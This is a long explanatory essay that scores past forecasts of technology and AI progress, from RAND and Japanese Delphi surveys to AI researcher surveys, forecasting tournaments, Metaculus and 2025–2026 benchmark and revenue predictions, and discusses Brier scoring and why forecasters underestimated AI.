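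It is unclear how well the poll represents the field. AI Impacts' *Michie Survey* notes that Michie's paper says little about the method and that Michie may not have run the poll. Nobody knows how many people declined to answer.

### RAND's panels

*Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study* (Gordon and Helmer, 1964) describes an earlier, more elaborate survey by the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. RAND approached about 150 experts and received answers from 82, of whom 42 were RAND staff or consultants. Six panels, on subjects such as automation, space and weapons, each answered four questionnaires about two months apart.

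This was a Delphi survey, in which the experts did not meet. They gave probabilities for each event, and Gordon and Helmer used these to work out the year by which each expert gave it a 50% chance of having happened. The two researchers then told the panel the median and the range of the middle half of the answers, asked people with unusual views for their reasons, and let everyone answer again. The aim was to let experts learn from each other without being swayed by a persuasive speaker or reluctant to back down in public. Gartner's analysts lack this protection because they negotiate the positions of their dots in meetings.

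Answers in a Delphi survey usually converge, but the group may converge on the wrong date. When RAND asked when drugs that change people's personalities would be widely used, the median answer moved from 2050 to 2000 and then to 1983 within a few months. Gordon and Helmer had reworded the question between rounds, and the members of the panel had changed, so they could not tell why the date moved. Yokoo and Koshiba's *The 10th Science and Technology Foresight* also found that repeating the questions in Japan's tenth national Delphi survey made answers converge, especially on timing.

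RAND's automation panel considered several kinds of AI:

- an automatic translator with correct grammar
- automated interpretation of medical symptoms
- robots that collect refuse and do housework
- a machine that understands standard IQ tests and scores above 150
- a direct connection between a person's brain and a computer.

The item closest to neural computing was the factory production of computers "with motivation by education", which probably meant machines that people would train instead of program.

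The science panel also predicted that automatic translators would arrive before reliable weather forecasts, which it expected by 1975. By about 1975, the American air force was using a crude program to translate Russian. Machine translation became fluent only in the 2010s, when neural networks took over. The forecast could therefore count as correct if crude translations are enough, but it was about 40 years too optimistic about good ones.

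Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, quotes a 1964 forecast, apparently from the same study, that automation would advance to "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000. Muehlhauser asks whether a machine would count if it did well only on IQ tests, or if it beat people at chess. Deep Blue had beaten people at chess by 2000, but until the 2020s no program could do well on all parts of an ordinary IQ test, which mixes words and diagrams. The panel's own definition required the machine to answer printed questions in English, and by that definition the forecast was more than 20 years too optimistic.

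The automation panel also got the order of events wrong. It expected office automation to displace a quarter of the workforce before a computer could translate with correct grammar, but machine translation of that quality came first by a wide margin.

Some of RAND's errors were in the other direction. Bauman (2020) notes in *How Accurate Were Predictions for the Future?* that the experts expected the world population to reach 8 billion by 2100, when it had nearly done so by 2020. Bauman also counts artificial organs and oral contraceptives among the successful predictions. Gordon and Helmer had themselves warned that the method could not find "unexpected, spectacular, unanticipated breakthroughs".

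### Japan's national surveys

Japan has run a national Delphi survey about every five years since 1971. The first five, from 1971 to 1992, covered about 4,300 topics, and each survey drew between 1,300 and 2,500 responses. Yokoo (2011) reports in *Have Past Foresight exercises been able to correctly indicate future directions?* that expert panels reviewed all the topics in about 2009 and judged that around 70% had come true, fully or partly.

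That figure is impressive, but "partly" is a broad category, and the figure does not measure timing. The reviewers did not compare predicted dates with actual ones, because it was often hard to say when a technology had arrived. Something that experts in 1971 expected by 1985 would count as a success even if it arrived in 2008. The survey therefore gives no average error in years, though some individual topics show whether the predictions were too early or too late.

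Cancer treatment is the clearest case of repeated overoptimism. In 1977, experts expected a practical way to stop cancer from spreading through the body by 1993. In 1992 they expected it by 2007 or 2011, depending on the panel, and in 2009 by 2023. In every survey that included the question, the expected date was 14 to 21 years away, so the joke that AI is always 20 years away fits forecasts of cancer treatment better than forecasts of AI.

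Cloning came sooner than experts forecast. Shortly before scientists announced the birth of Dolly the sheep in February 1997, experts said that cloning livestock from body cells would take until 2015. Yokoo suggests that Delphi surveys are bad at predicting breakthroughs because the median doesn't reflect the few respondents who expect them. Reviewers judged that 29 of the 46 life science topics that the 1992 panel had expected after 2010 had at least partly come true by the end of 2009. In energy and space, only one or two had.

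The AI and neural topics include both kinds of error:

| Topic | Survey | Expected | Reviewers' verdict in 2009 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming a computer by voice | 1977 | 1996 | Not realized; little need for it |
| Rapid development of large programs without errors | 1992 | 2009 | Not realized; technical difficulty |
| AI that mimics the brain's thought processes | 1992 | 2017 | Partly realized |
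| A direct interface between brain and computer | 1992 | 2020 | Partly realized |

The verdict on AI is surprising, because deep learning's breakthrough in image recognition was still three years away in 2009, and it is hard to think of a program from that time that mimicked human thought in more than a narrow way. The 1992 experts' forecast of 2017 looks better than their reviewers' verdict. It was a very good guess from 25 years away if deep neural networks count, but the topic may still be unrealized if it requires a program that thinks as the brain does.

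The forecast for the interface was more clearly pessimistic. In 2004 a paralyzed man used a brain implant to move a computer cursor, which fulfills a forecast that someone would develop such an interface, but not a forecast that many people would use it. Voice programming arrived about 30 years later than forecast. Programmers can now tell a coding assistant aloud what they want, though this is probably not what anyone meant by voice programming in 1977.

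Some topics went unrealized because a different technology met the need that experts had foreseen. Reviewers gave this reason for around 30% of the unrealized topics in the 1987 and 1992 surveys, and it was more common in computing and communications than in other fields. For example, experts expected a worldwide network based on ISDN, a digital telephone standard, by 2004, but the internet made it unnecessary. Neuromorphic chips lost to GPUs in much the same way.

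### How technology forecasts do in general

Several researchers have graded long-range forecasts of technology more broadly. Their results vary enormously, partly because they define success differently:

| Study | Forecasts | What counts as success | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Albright | 100 innovations "very likely" by 2000, from a 1967 book | Good average rating from eight experts | About 45% |
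| Fye and colleagues | Forecasts 11 or more years ahead | Happens close to the predicted year | 14% |
| Kott and Perconti | 81 military technologies for 2020, from the 1990s | Exists as a tested system somewhere in the world | "Quite high" |
| Yokoo | About 4,300 topics, from 1971 to 1992 | Fully or partly realized by about 2009 | About 70% |

*An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013) used the strictest standard, counting a forecast as correct if its error was no more than 30% of the time between the forecast and its target date. A forecast made in 2000 for 2020 would be correct if the event happened between 2014 and 2026. Forecasts for the next ten years passed about 38% of the time, compared with 14% for longer ones. The standard still allows large errors in forecasts of very distant events. The people who answered "50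 years" in Michie's poll will pass if human-level AI arrives by 2037.

Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, were more lenient. They left out vague predictions, removed caveats such as "if sufficient progress is made", and gave partial credit. A forecast could be counted as correct even if the technology was not in wide use or regular service. That standard makes sense for weapons, since armies may not buy one until they need it, but it would also make Gartner's forecasts of mainstream adoption look much better. Ten civilian scientists working for the US Army graded the forecasts. Kott and Perconti also found that accuracy differed greatly between forecasts of information technologies and forecasts of technologies meant to have physical effects, so an average for all technology can be misleading.

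Forecasts about computing have generally been more accurate than those in other fields. In *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, Albright (2002) judged about 80% of the 1967 predictions by the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener on computers and communication correct, compared with less than about 50% in every other field. Fye and colleagues also found that forecasts about computers and robots were more accurate than others, but they could not tell why from their data. One likely reason is that computer chips improved at a steady rate for decades. Another is that some of the computing forecasts were easy. "Pervasive business use of computers" was one of the highest-rated predictions on Kahn and Wiener's list, and many large companies already had computers in 1967.

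But Kahn and Wiener were badly overconfident. They wrote that they would probably agree with 90 to 95% of the claims that these innovations were very likely by 2000. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”*, argues that they probably meant 90 to 95% of the innovations would happen. On that reading, even their 80% accuracy in computing fell short, and their 45% accuracy overall was about half what they expected. The worst-rated predictions included human hibernation and mining with nuclear explosives.

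Fye and colleagues, however, found that the forecasts they studied were as likely to overestimate as to underestimate the time an event would take. This is perhaps the best evidence against the idea that technology forecasters are always too optimistic, although it would be weaker if the comparison left out events that had not happened yet. They also found that experts were best at predicting whether something would happen, while quantitative methods, such as extending a trend, were best at predicting when. This fits the Japanese results, where most of the topics came true but some of the dates were off by decades.

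Muehlhauser (2019) looked for better evidence and concluded that it was difficult to learn much from past long-range forecasts. Many are too vague to grade, and few come with probabilities. Forecasters also had little reason to try hard if nobody planned to check their answers. There is usually no baseline either, so accuracy is hard to judge. Getting 80% right is excellent if an ordinary educated person would have managed 40%, but poor if that person would have managed 85%. Muehlhauser also commissioned a new study from one of Fye's colleagues, but found its results hard to learn from too.

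One rare exception is a 1981 exercise on mental health care, which Kott and Perconti describe. The forecasters predicted that nine developments would happen and nine would not, and 13 of the 18 predictions were right after 30 years. Someone who tossed a coin for each prediction would do at least that well about 5% of the time. The forecasters probably had some skill, but 18 predictions are too few to estimate how much.

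### Surveys of AI researchers

The largest surveys about human-level AI come from AI Impacts, which has asked nearly the same questions in several rounds. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports the results from 2022 and 2023 and compares them with those from 2016. The respondents had all published at leading AI conferences or, for the 2023 survey, in a leading journal.

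| Round | Respondents | Response rate | 50% chance: all tasks | 50% chance: all jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 21% | 2061 | 2136 |
| 2022 | 738 | 17% | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 2047 | 2116 |

"All tasks" means machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, without help. "All jobs" means they could do the same for every occupation. Both questions are about what is possible, so the answers don't depend on whether companies choose to replace their staff.

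The forecast date for all tasks hardly moved in the six years to 2022, then moved 13 years closer in little more than a year. The 2022 survey closed in August, about four months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The larger sample probably doesn't fully explain the change, since researchers from the newly added conferences and journal gave similar answers to the rest. If most of the 2022 respondents had expected something like ChatGPT to appear that year, its release should not have changed the average so much.

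With response rates this low, the people who answered could differ from those who did not. Grace and colleagues found that most groups responded at similar rates. This is reassuring, but they could compare only characteristics they knew for everyone, which did not include what the 85% who did not respond thought about AI.

The dates in the table also come from an average of the respondents' forecasts, not from a typical researcher's forecast. Each respondent gave three pairs of a year and a probability. Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to each person's answers, averaged the curves, and found the year in which the average reached 50%. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* reports that taking the median of the answers instead would change the result a lot, but expresses very low confidence that this would be an improvement.

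In *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?*, AlexChalk (2025) asked for newer results, and Grace replied in July 2025 that those of a 2024 survey should be out soon. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes a project that surveys fewer people in more depth. Its panel began in June 2025 and completed three surveys in its first months. The experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each survey and explained their answers in writing. Because the same panel answers repeatedly, researchers can see whether individuals change their minds, which is impossible when each survey draws a new sample.

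### All tasks and all jobs

In 2023, researchers expected machines to be able to do every task by 2047, but every job only by 2116. This 69-year gap is implausibly large, because a job consists mostly of tasks. If a machine can do everything a surgeon does better and more cheaply, it can do the surgeon's job. The gap between the two columns of dates was more than 60 years in all three rounds.

Grace and colleagues do not know why the forecasts for jobs and tasks differ by 69 years. The researchers who answered about jobs had first considered four occupations, including surgeon and truck driver, and had tried to think of an occupation that would be among the last to be automated. Thinking of a difficult example may have made them more cautious. Only the question about tasks included an instruction to assume that no major disaster would interrupt science. That difference might explain part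 of the gap, but it could hardly explain all 69 years unless researchers thought such a disaster very likely.

A smaller change in wording also affected the answers. Grace and colleagues asked some people for the year in which all tasks would have a 50% chance of being possible. They asked others for the probability that it would happen within 10, 20 or 50 years. The first group's answers implied that the 50% point was 17 years away, and the second group's implied 34. The same survey therefore supports 2040, 2047, 2057 or 2116, and a journalist can choose a date that makes experts seem excited or calm.

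This makes it very hard to say whether the surveys are too optimistic or too pessimistic about human-level AI. If machines can do every task by 2045, the 2047 forecast will be nearly right and the 2116 forecast about 70 years too late, though both came from the same profession in the same month. The averages are much better evidence that researchers have no settled view than of when human-level AI will arrive. Changes between survey rounds are more informative, because the wording stayed nearly the same.

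### Milestones that have come due

The surveys also covered narrower milestones, which are easier to check. The table lists some of them, with the year by which researchers thought each had a 50% chance of being possible. Most of the dates from the 2016 survey are approximate.

| Milestone | Survey | 50% date | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win the World Series of Poker | 2016 | 2020 | About on time; a program beat top professionals in 2019 |
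| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop worker | 2016 | 2022 | Late |
| Write simple programs in Python | 2016 | 2024 | About three years early |
| Translate as well as a fluent amateur | 2016 | 2024 | About on time for major languages |
| Write a good high-school history essay | 2016 | 2026 | About three years early |
| Match the best humans at Go after the same number of games | 2016 | 2034 | Open |
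| Match the best students in the Putnam mathematics contest | 2016 | 2050 | About 25 years early |
| Prove theorems fit for top mathematics journals | 2016 | 2066 | About 40 years early |
| Build a payment website from scratch | 2023 | By 2028 | Early |
| Solve a problem such as a Millennium Prize problem | 2023 | After 2033 | At least seven years early |
| Install the wiring in a house | 2023 | After 2033 | Open |

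The researchers' 2034 forecast for Go was for a program that plays as well as the best humans after practicing on only as many games as they do. Google DeepMind's AlphaGo program had already beaten Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, in March 2016, before the first survey. A professional might play tens of thousands of games in a lifetime, whereas one version of AlphaGo's successor played nearly five million against itself in three days. Readers who take 2034 as a forecast of the Lee Sedol match will think the researchers were 18 years too pessimistic, but the forecast has not yet come due.

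The forecasts of mathematical milestones were the most striking errors. As Live Science reported in *Why would you ruin your career?*, OpenAI's agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a Millennium Prize problem about the equations of fluid flow, in September 2026. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the method after hearing of his unpublished work, which OpenAI denies having seen. The dispute bears on who deserves the credit and, to a lesser extent, on whether the agents solved the problem unaided. The forecast was still wrong, because AI had reached this level years before most researchers expected.

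Experts were still divided shortly before AI solved a Millennium Prize problem. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a quarter of the experts in a 2025 survey gave AI at least an 81% chance of solving one by 2040, while another quarter gave it 30% or less. The more confident group looks better, but its forecast also allowed for a much later solution, up to 2040.

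The table's long-dated forecasts cannot yet have proved too optimistic, so we cannot infer from the table that AI researchers are pessimists in general. The fairest test uses milestones whose dates have arrived. Of the five in the table, two came early, two were about on time, and one was late. Good median forecasts should produce roughly that mix, though five examples prove little. The long-dated errors in mathematics are still too large to dismiss, because a forecaster who gives a milestone a 50% chance within 50 years should be surprised to see it in ten. But the same advance in mathematical reasoning produced all three errors, so they should not count as independent failures.

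The researchers' own revisions, by contrast, seem to suggest that progress had disappointed them, but the survey method exaggerates this. Grace and colleagues compared 18 milestones from 2016 with later rounds, and the forecast dates for 15 had moved later. The curve they fitted to each answer starts at the date of the survey, so it can never put a milestone in the past. A milestone that AI has already reached will therefore seem to recede with each new survey. In October 2023, almost a year after ChatGPT's release, the average answer still had AI learning to write a good history essay in the future.

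Most clearly, researchers underestimated progress on tasks involving text and symbols and were too optimistic about at least one physical task. They expected AI to fold laundry 28 years before it succeeded in the Putnam contest, but the Putnam success came first. In 2023 they predicted that AI would need more than ten years to wire a house or solve a Millennium Prize problem. AI solved the mathematical problem within three years, but house wiring is still done by people.

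## Forecasts scored as probabilities since 2021

Surveys of AI researchers mostly ask about events that may be decades away, so nobody can check most of the answers yet. Since 2021, several groups have collected probabilities for events one to five years ahead, and the deadlines for many of those forecasts have now passed.

### How to grade a probability

A probability forecast has a defined event and a deadline, so once the deadline passes, anyone can compare the probability with what happened. A dot at the peak of the hype cycle can't be checked this way because it doesn't refer to any particular event. Gartner's dated predictions have events and deadlines, but no probabilities.

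The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. A forecast of 2% scores (0.02 − 1)² = 0.96 if the event happens, close to the worst possible score of 1, and 0.0004 if it does not. A forecast of 50% scores 0.25 either way.

The score gives forecasters a reason to be honest. Someone who believes the chance is 2% and says so has an expected score of 0.02 × 0.96 + 0.98 × 0.0004, or about 0.020. Saying 10% to look more cautious would raise the expected score to 0.026, which is worse.

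A score of 0.96 is very poor, but a single event is weak evidence about a forecaster. Events with a 2% chance happen about once in fifty cases, so a good forecaster who answers hundreds of questions will have several scores like this. A better test is how often the events rated unlikely happen, but the choice of score still matters. A forecaster who says 2% four times and is wrong once has an average Brier score of 0.24, slightly better than the 0.25 from saying 50% every time, even though one failure in four is far more than 2%. The logarithmic score, another common measure, penalizes confident mistakes more heavily and would put the same forecaster well behind one who always says 50%.

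### Steinhardt's contest

In August 2021 the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt and his group started a contest to predict the best AI scores on four benchmarks, or standard tests for AI systems. These included MATH, a set of problems from mathematics contests, and MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions from high school to postgraduate level. Forecasters gave probabilities for what the best scores would be on June 30 of each year from 2022 to 2025. The contest ran on Hypermind, a platform that pays people for accurate forecasts, and each benchmark had a prize pool of $5,000.

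The best score on MATH was 6.9% when the contest began. *AI Forecasting One Year In*, Steinhardt's review of the first results, gives the forecast for June 2022 as 12.7% and the actual score as 50.3%. On MMLU the forecasters expected 57.1%, and the result was about 68%. The forecasters had assigned both results very low probabilities. Progress was somewhat faster than expected on a test of video recognition, and somewhat slower on a test of whether image-recognition programs can cope with pictures altered to fool them.

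A MATH score above 50% came in 2022, three years earlier than the forecasters had expected. Steinhardt had thought that even reaching it by 2025 would be surprisingly fast.

The forecasters had some excuses for the miss. The 50.3% result came out on the day of the deadline, so a one-day delay would have made them look much better. Hypermind's software also limited how wide a range they could give. Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, thought there was a 40% chance that this limit explained his miss on MMLU, but was fairly sure it did not explain his miss on MATH. Steinhardt also paid about $2,500 for a separate forecast from Samotsvety, a group with a good track record. Samotsvety faced no such limit, yet it gave AI only about a one in four chance of scoring above 50.3% by 2026.

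A reader of Steinhardt's review cited as a precedent LAMBADA, an older language benchmark on which the best score rose from 7.3% to 49% within a year of its introduction. Few people had tried MATH by the summer of 2021, so a low score was weak evidence that the problems were hard for AI. That was a reason to give a much wider range, though it is easier to see in hindsight.

Steinhardt suspected that most machine learning researchers would have done even worse. One person had told his group that MATH was pointless because it was so far beyond what AI could do. According to *AI Forecasting Two Years In* (2023), Steinhardt and the experts he talked to had also underestimated progress. None of them had written down a forecast beforehand, so this evidence is anecdotal, and Steinhardt registered his own forecasts for the following year.

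### The 2022 tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022 and ended about a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* explains that the organizer, the Forecasting Research Institute, wanted to compare two groups that might know something about humanity's future. These were experts on dangers such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics, and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-term predictions. The 169 participants made forecasts and tried to persuade each other.

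When the Forecasting Research Institute published *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, 38 of the 172 questions had known answers. The table gives the probability each group had assigned to the actual outcome for four questions about AI. QuALITY is a test of reading comprehension on long texts.

| What happened | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI reached its actual score on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
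| AI reached its actual score on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| AI reached its actual score on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| AI performed at gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

AI systems reached the gold-medal level in July 2025, so the superforecasters' forecast of 2.3% has a Brier score of 0.95 and the experts' forecast of 8.6% has a score of 0.84. The experts did better because they gave the event nearly four times the probability, but both groups did far worse than someone who had said 50%.

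The same improvements in language models raised all four scores, so the four misses were not independent. If they had been, the superforecasters' probabilities would imply a chance of about 1 in 32,000 that all four events would happen, which is too low to put down to bad luck. If the Olympiad medal guaranteed the other three results, the chance would be 2.3%, or 1 in 43. The true figure is between these extremes, probably much closer to 1 in 43. Even 1 in 43 is an embarrassing result for the superforecasters. For the experts, the same calculation gives a range from 1 in 500 to 1 in 12, and 1 in 12 is not very surprising.

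The forecasters were too pessimistic about software but, in the same months, too optimistic about industrial equipment. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Superforecasters also expected machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air to capture 32 times as much as they did, and experts expected 60 times as much. The surveys of AI researchers show a similar pattern, with laundry-folding robots behind the forecasts and mathematics ahead of them.

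Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, and both were far more accurate than educated members of the public. But individual forecasters failed to beat two simple rules, assuming that nothing would change and extending the current trend. The rules had an advantage because many of the questions concerned unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly. The median of the group's forecasts was considerably more accurate than a typical member's forecasts, but it did not beat extending the trend.

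### Metaculus's record

Metaculus is a website where thousands of volunteers give probabilities for future events. By early 2023 it had resolved 64 yes-or-no questions about AI. The community forecast had an average Brier score of 0.207 on them (lower is better), and a version that gives more weight to people with good records scored 0.182. Since always answering 50% scores 0.25, one critic had described the site's performance on AI as close to chance.

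Metaculus replied that even a perfect forecaster would score badly on questions that are truly uncertain. If an event has a 30% chance and the forecaster says 30%, the expected score is 0.3 × 0.7² + 0.7 × 0.3² = 0.21. The site also simulated results assuming that all the community's probabilities were exactly right, and the score was still worse than 0.207 nearly a quarter of the time, purely by chance.

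This is good evidence against the charge of guessing, even though it comes from the site itself, but 64 questions are too few to establish that the forecasts were well calibrated. A Brier score also doesn't show whether the probabilities were too high or too low. A forecaster gets the same score for giving a 10% chance to something that happens as for giving a 90% chance to something that doesn't.

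Open Philanthropy (2023) examined the direction of forecasting errors in a tournament on AI progress that it had paid Metaculus to run. Of the 111 questions, 69 had clear answers by June 2023. The forecasts showed no overall bias, partly because errors in opposite directions cancelled out. Forecasters underestimated benchmark scores and overestimated the growth of computing power and of the number of research papers. They also slightly overestimated economic measures, such as the stock market value of technology companies, but that error was small enough that it could be due to chance.

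The overestimates may have little to do with AI. Some of the questions on computing power concerned a ranking of supercomputers, most of which run scientific simulations, and the number of papers in any six months depends heavily on conference deadlines. *An examination of Metaculus’ resolved AI predictions*, a review from 2021, had found weak evidence that Metaculus forecasters expected AI to progress faster than it did. The evidence that forecasters underestimate AI therefore comes mainly from benchmarks and from 2022 onwards.

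### Forecasts for 2025 and 2026

At the end of 2024, the website AI Digest collected forecasts of AI's progress over the following year from 421 people. Most had some experience in AI, usually five years or less. Half of them expected that by 2030 machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people, so this group seemed especially likely to overestimate AI's progress.

The Forecasting Research Institute runs the expert panel that began in June 2025 and puts the same questions to superforecasters and members of the public for comparison. *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares some of the panel's forecasts, including Todd's own, with results up to October 2026. The table combines the panel's forecasts with the AI Digest survey's, which come from Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*. Revenue figures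 show what a company would earn in a year if sales continued at their current pace.

| Kind | Question | Forecast | Result | Forecast was |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | Machine learning research problems (RE-Bench), 2025 | 1.1 | 1.13 | About right |
| Capability | Very hard mathematics problems (FrontierMath), 2025 | 40% | 40.7% | About right |
| Capability | Repairs to real software (SWE-bench Verified), 2025 | 88% | 80.9% | Too high |
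| Capability | Simple tasks on a computer (OSWorld), 2025 | 60% | 72.6% | Too low |
| Capability | Hacking contests (Cybench), 2025 | 62% | 82% | Too low |
| Capability | Length of software task that AI completes 80% of the time, end of 2026 | 3.4 hours | 3.1 hours by May 2026 | Almost certainly too low |
| Adoption | Share of work tasks done with help from AI, end of 2025 | 4% | 5.7% | Too low |
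| Revenue | OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, end of 2025 | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | Too low |
| Revenue | OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 | Too low |
| Public opinion | Americans who call technology the country's biggest problem, 2025 | 2% | About 0.6% | Too high |

Respondents to the AI Digest survey also gave probabilities that OpenAI would raise its own ratings of how dangerous its models were. The median forecasts were 60% for hacking, 65% for acting without human control, and 30% for help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. OpenAI raised all three. The Brier scores are 0.16, 0.12 and 0.49, for an average of 0.26, which is slightly worse than answering 50% each time. Three related questions are a very small sample, and the outcomes depended on OpenAI's judgment as well as its models, but the one large error was again an underestimate.

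### Errors about capability

The benchmark forecasts for 2025 were much better than those for 2022. Optimistic forecasters got two of the five benchmarks almost exactly right, guessed too low on two and too high on one. Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecasting researcher who came third of the 421, wrote on the blog Planned Obsolescence that her benchmark forecasts had been somewhat too high. At the end of 2025, one might have concluded that forecasters had learned from their earlier mistakes.

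Progress in 2026 again exceeded the forecasts. The best FrontierMath score rose from about 40% at the end of 2025 to 94% by September 2026. Todd had expected 32% by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030, both higher than most of the panel's forecasts. Cotra's January forecast of the length of software tasks AI could do looked clearly too low by early March, according to Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026).

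The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) describes a survey that opened on April 20. At the time, AI could complete software tasks that take a human expert 1.5 hours, with an 80% success rate. The median expert on the panel expected that length to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On May 8, before the survey had closed, the evaluation group METR reported 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. Most of the increase the experts had expected over about eight months was reported within three weeks.

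Mathematics produced the largest error. In 2025 the median expert on *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* gave a 60% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem, or substantially help to solve one, by 2040. OpenAI's agents solved one in September 2026. The 60% forecast has a Brier score of 0.16, better than a 50% forecast would have, but the score ignores how early the event came. If the chance was the same each year, 60% over 15 years implies about 6% a year, and only about 7% by September 2026. Todd gave it 7% by the end of 2027. The median researcher in a survey from December 2024 had expected it in about 2054.

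Some forecasts did prove slightly too optimistic. Todd found that what the leaders of AI companies predicted within six months tended to take six to 18 months. Events have moved at 70% to 90% of the pace set out in AI 2027, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research within a few years. Todd's selection of forecasts could have favored his conclusion, because he had argued in March 2025 that AI might reach human level by 2030. But he counts himself among those who underestimated AI progress, and most of the forecasts in the table come from surveys he did not run.

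### Errors about adoption and the economy

The people in the AI Digest survey were right about benchmarks but underestimated revenue. They expected three leading companies to reach $16 billion in revenue by the end of 2025, and the companies reached nearly twice that. This conflicts with the common view that AI improves quickly on tests but slowly in usefulness. Epoch AI quotes a version of that view from Dwarkesh Patel, who wrote that models become more impressive as fast as the optimists predict and more useful only as fast as the skeptics predict. If so, forecasters who were right about benchmarks should have overestimated revenue.

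Part of the error came from the survey itself, which gave a starting figure of $4.7 billion based on an old number for OpenAI. The true figure at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. Many forecasters expected revenue to double or triple in a year, but it grew 4.8-fold, so even tripling the correct figure gives $19.2 billion, which is still much too low. Cotra was also "much too bearish" about revenue. Even AI 2027 forecast only $38 billion for the largest AI company in September 2026, and Anthropic was actually earning about $65 billion by then. The main exception is Todd, whose median of $225 billion for the leading companies at the end of 2026 may turn out too high.

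Revenue is an imperfect measure of adoption because it can rise when a few software companies spend heavily, even if most offices work as they did before. The share of work tasks done with AI is closer to what Gartner means by adoption. Forecasters underestimated that share too, but by much less than revenue, predicting 4% when the actual figure was 5.7%.

Forecasts about jobs and economic growth have been roughly right. Most forecasters expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and Todd agrees that there has been none. They deserve only modest credit, because a forecast of no large effect within two years would have been correct for almost every technology in history. Still, their forecasts show that people who expected AI to be very capable did not automatically expect mass unemployment soon afterwards. AI Digest survey respondents who expected public worry about AI to soar,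 partly because of lost jobs, were wrong. In 2025 only about 0.6% of Americans named technology as the country's most important problem.

### From a few years to several decades

All of these forecasts except the one about the Millennium Prize were for only one to five years ahead, so a skeptic can object that they are weak evidence of how accurate forecasts for 2040 or 2060 will be. Fye and colleagues found that technology forecasts for more than ten years ahead were much less accurate than shorter-term ones. A forecaster can often predict two years ahead by extending a current trend, but over 20 years the trend may change, or the thing it measures may stop mattering.

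A good forecasting record over one year does not show whose long-range forecast to trust. In the 2022 tournament, people who did well on the short-range questions held much the same views about dangers by 2100 as those who did badly. In the AI Digest survey, people who expected machines to outdo humans at everything by 2030 were about as accurate on 2025 as those who expected it later. Epoch AI suggests a reason. Lifland, who helped to write AI 2027, and Ege Erdil, who has argued for a much longer wait, disagree largely about how well benchmark scores measure AI's progress towards doing everything people can. They could predict the same scores for 2027 and still differ by decades on when AI will reach that point.

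The reply is that short-term errors also shift the dates of later events. A long-range forecast usually assumes some path of progress, so if AI is already years ahead on that path, it should reach the end sooner. The panel's median expert gave AI an even chance of completing eight-hour software tasks with 80% success by 2030. METR reported a task length of 3.1 hours in May 2026, which is less than one and a half doublings short of eight. Even if the length doubled only once a year, AI would reach eight hours in about September 2027.

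This reasoning works well for a later milestone of the same kind. It is weaker for human-level AI, which may depend on something that no current benchmark measures, such as learning on the job. If robots or new ideas are the bottleneck, reaching a mathematics milestone three years earlier than forecast may bring human-level AI forward by three years, by one, or not at all.

Forecasters' long-range expectations have moved slightly in the direction predicted in the reply. In summer 2025 and again in spring 2026, the panel asked its members to rate how important AI would be by 2040 on a ten-point scale. Level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity, and level 9 is a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture. Among people who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. About three-quarters of the participants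 stayed within one point of their first answer.

The panel's date for human-level AI, which the question defined as an affordable system that beats 90% of professionals at nearly all of the non-physical work in every desk-based occupation, is still distant. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists, and a median date of 2050 if that happens. Together, these answers imply roughly a 40% chance by 2050 (half of 80%) and an even chance only some years later. The experts answered before AI solved the Millennium Prize problem, and a newer survey might give an earlier date.

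One case suggests that forecasters move their dates too little after a surprise. After the surprise on MATH in June 2022, a reader of Steinhardt's review noticed that Metaculus's forecast for an Olympiad gold medal had hardly changed. The superforecasters in that year's tournament still gave a gold medal by 2025 only a 2.3% chance. In this case the short-range error was a good warning about the next few years, but most forecasters ignored it. No scored forecast yet covers three decades, so this three-year case doesn't show whether short-range errors are as informative over that period.

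The tournament's next large batch of questions comes due in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that human-level AI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. If he has, their Brier scores will be 0.98 and 0.83 respectively. If he has not, both groups will score less than 0.01, so their scores will hardly differ.
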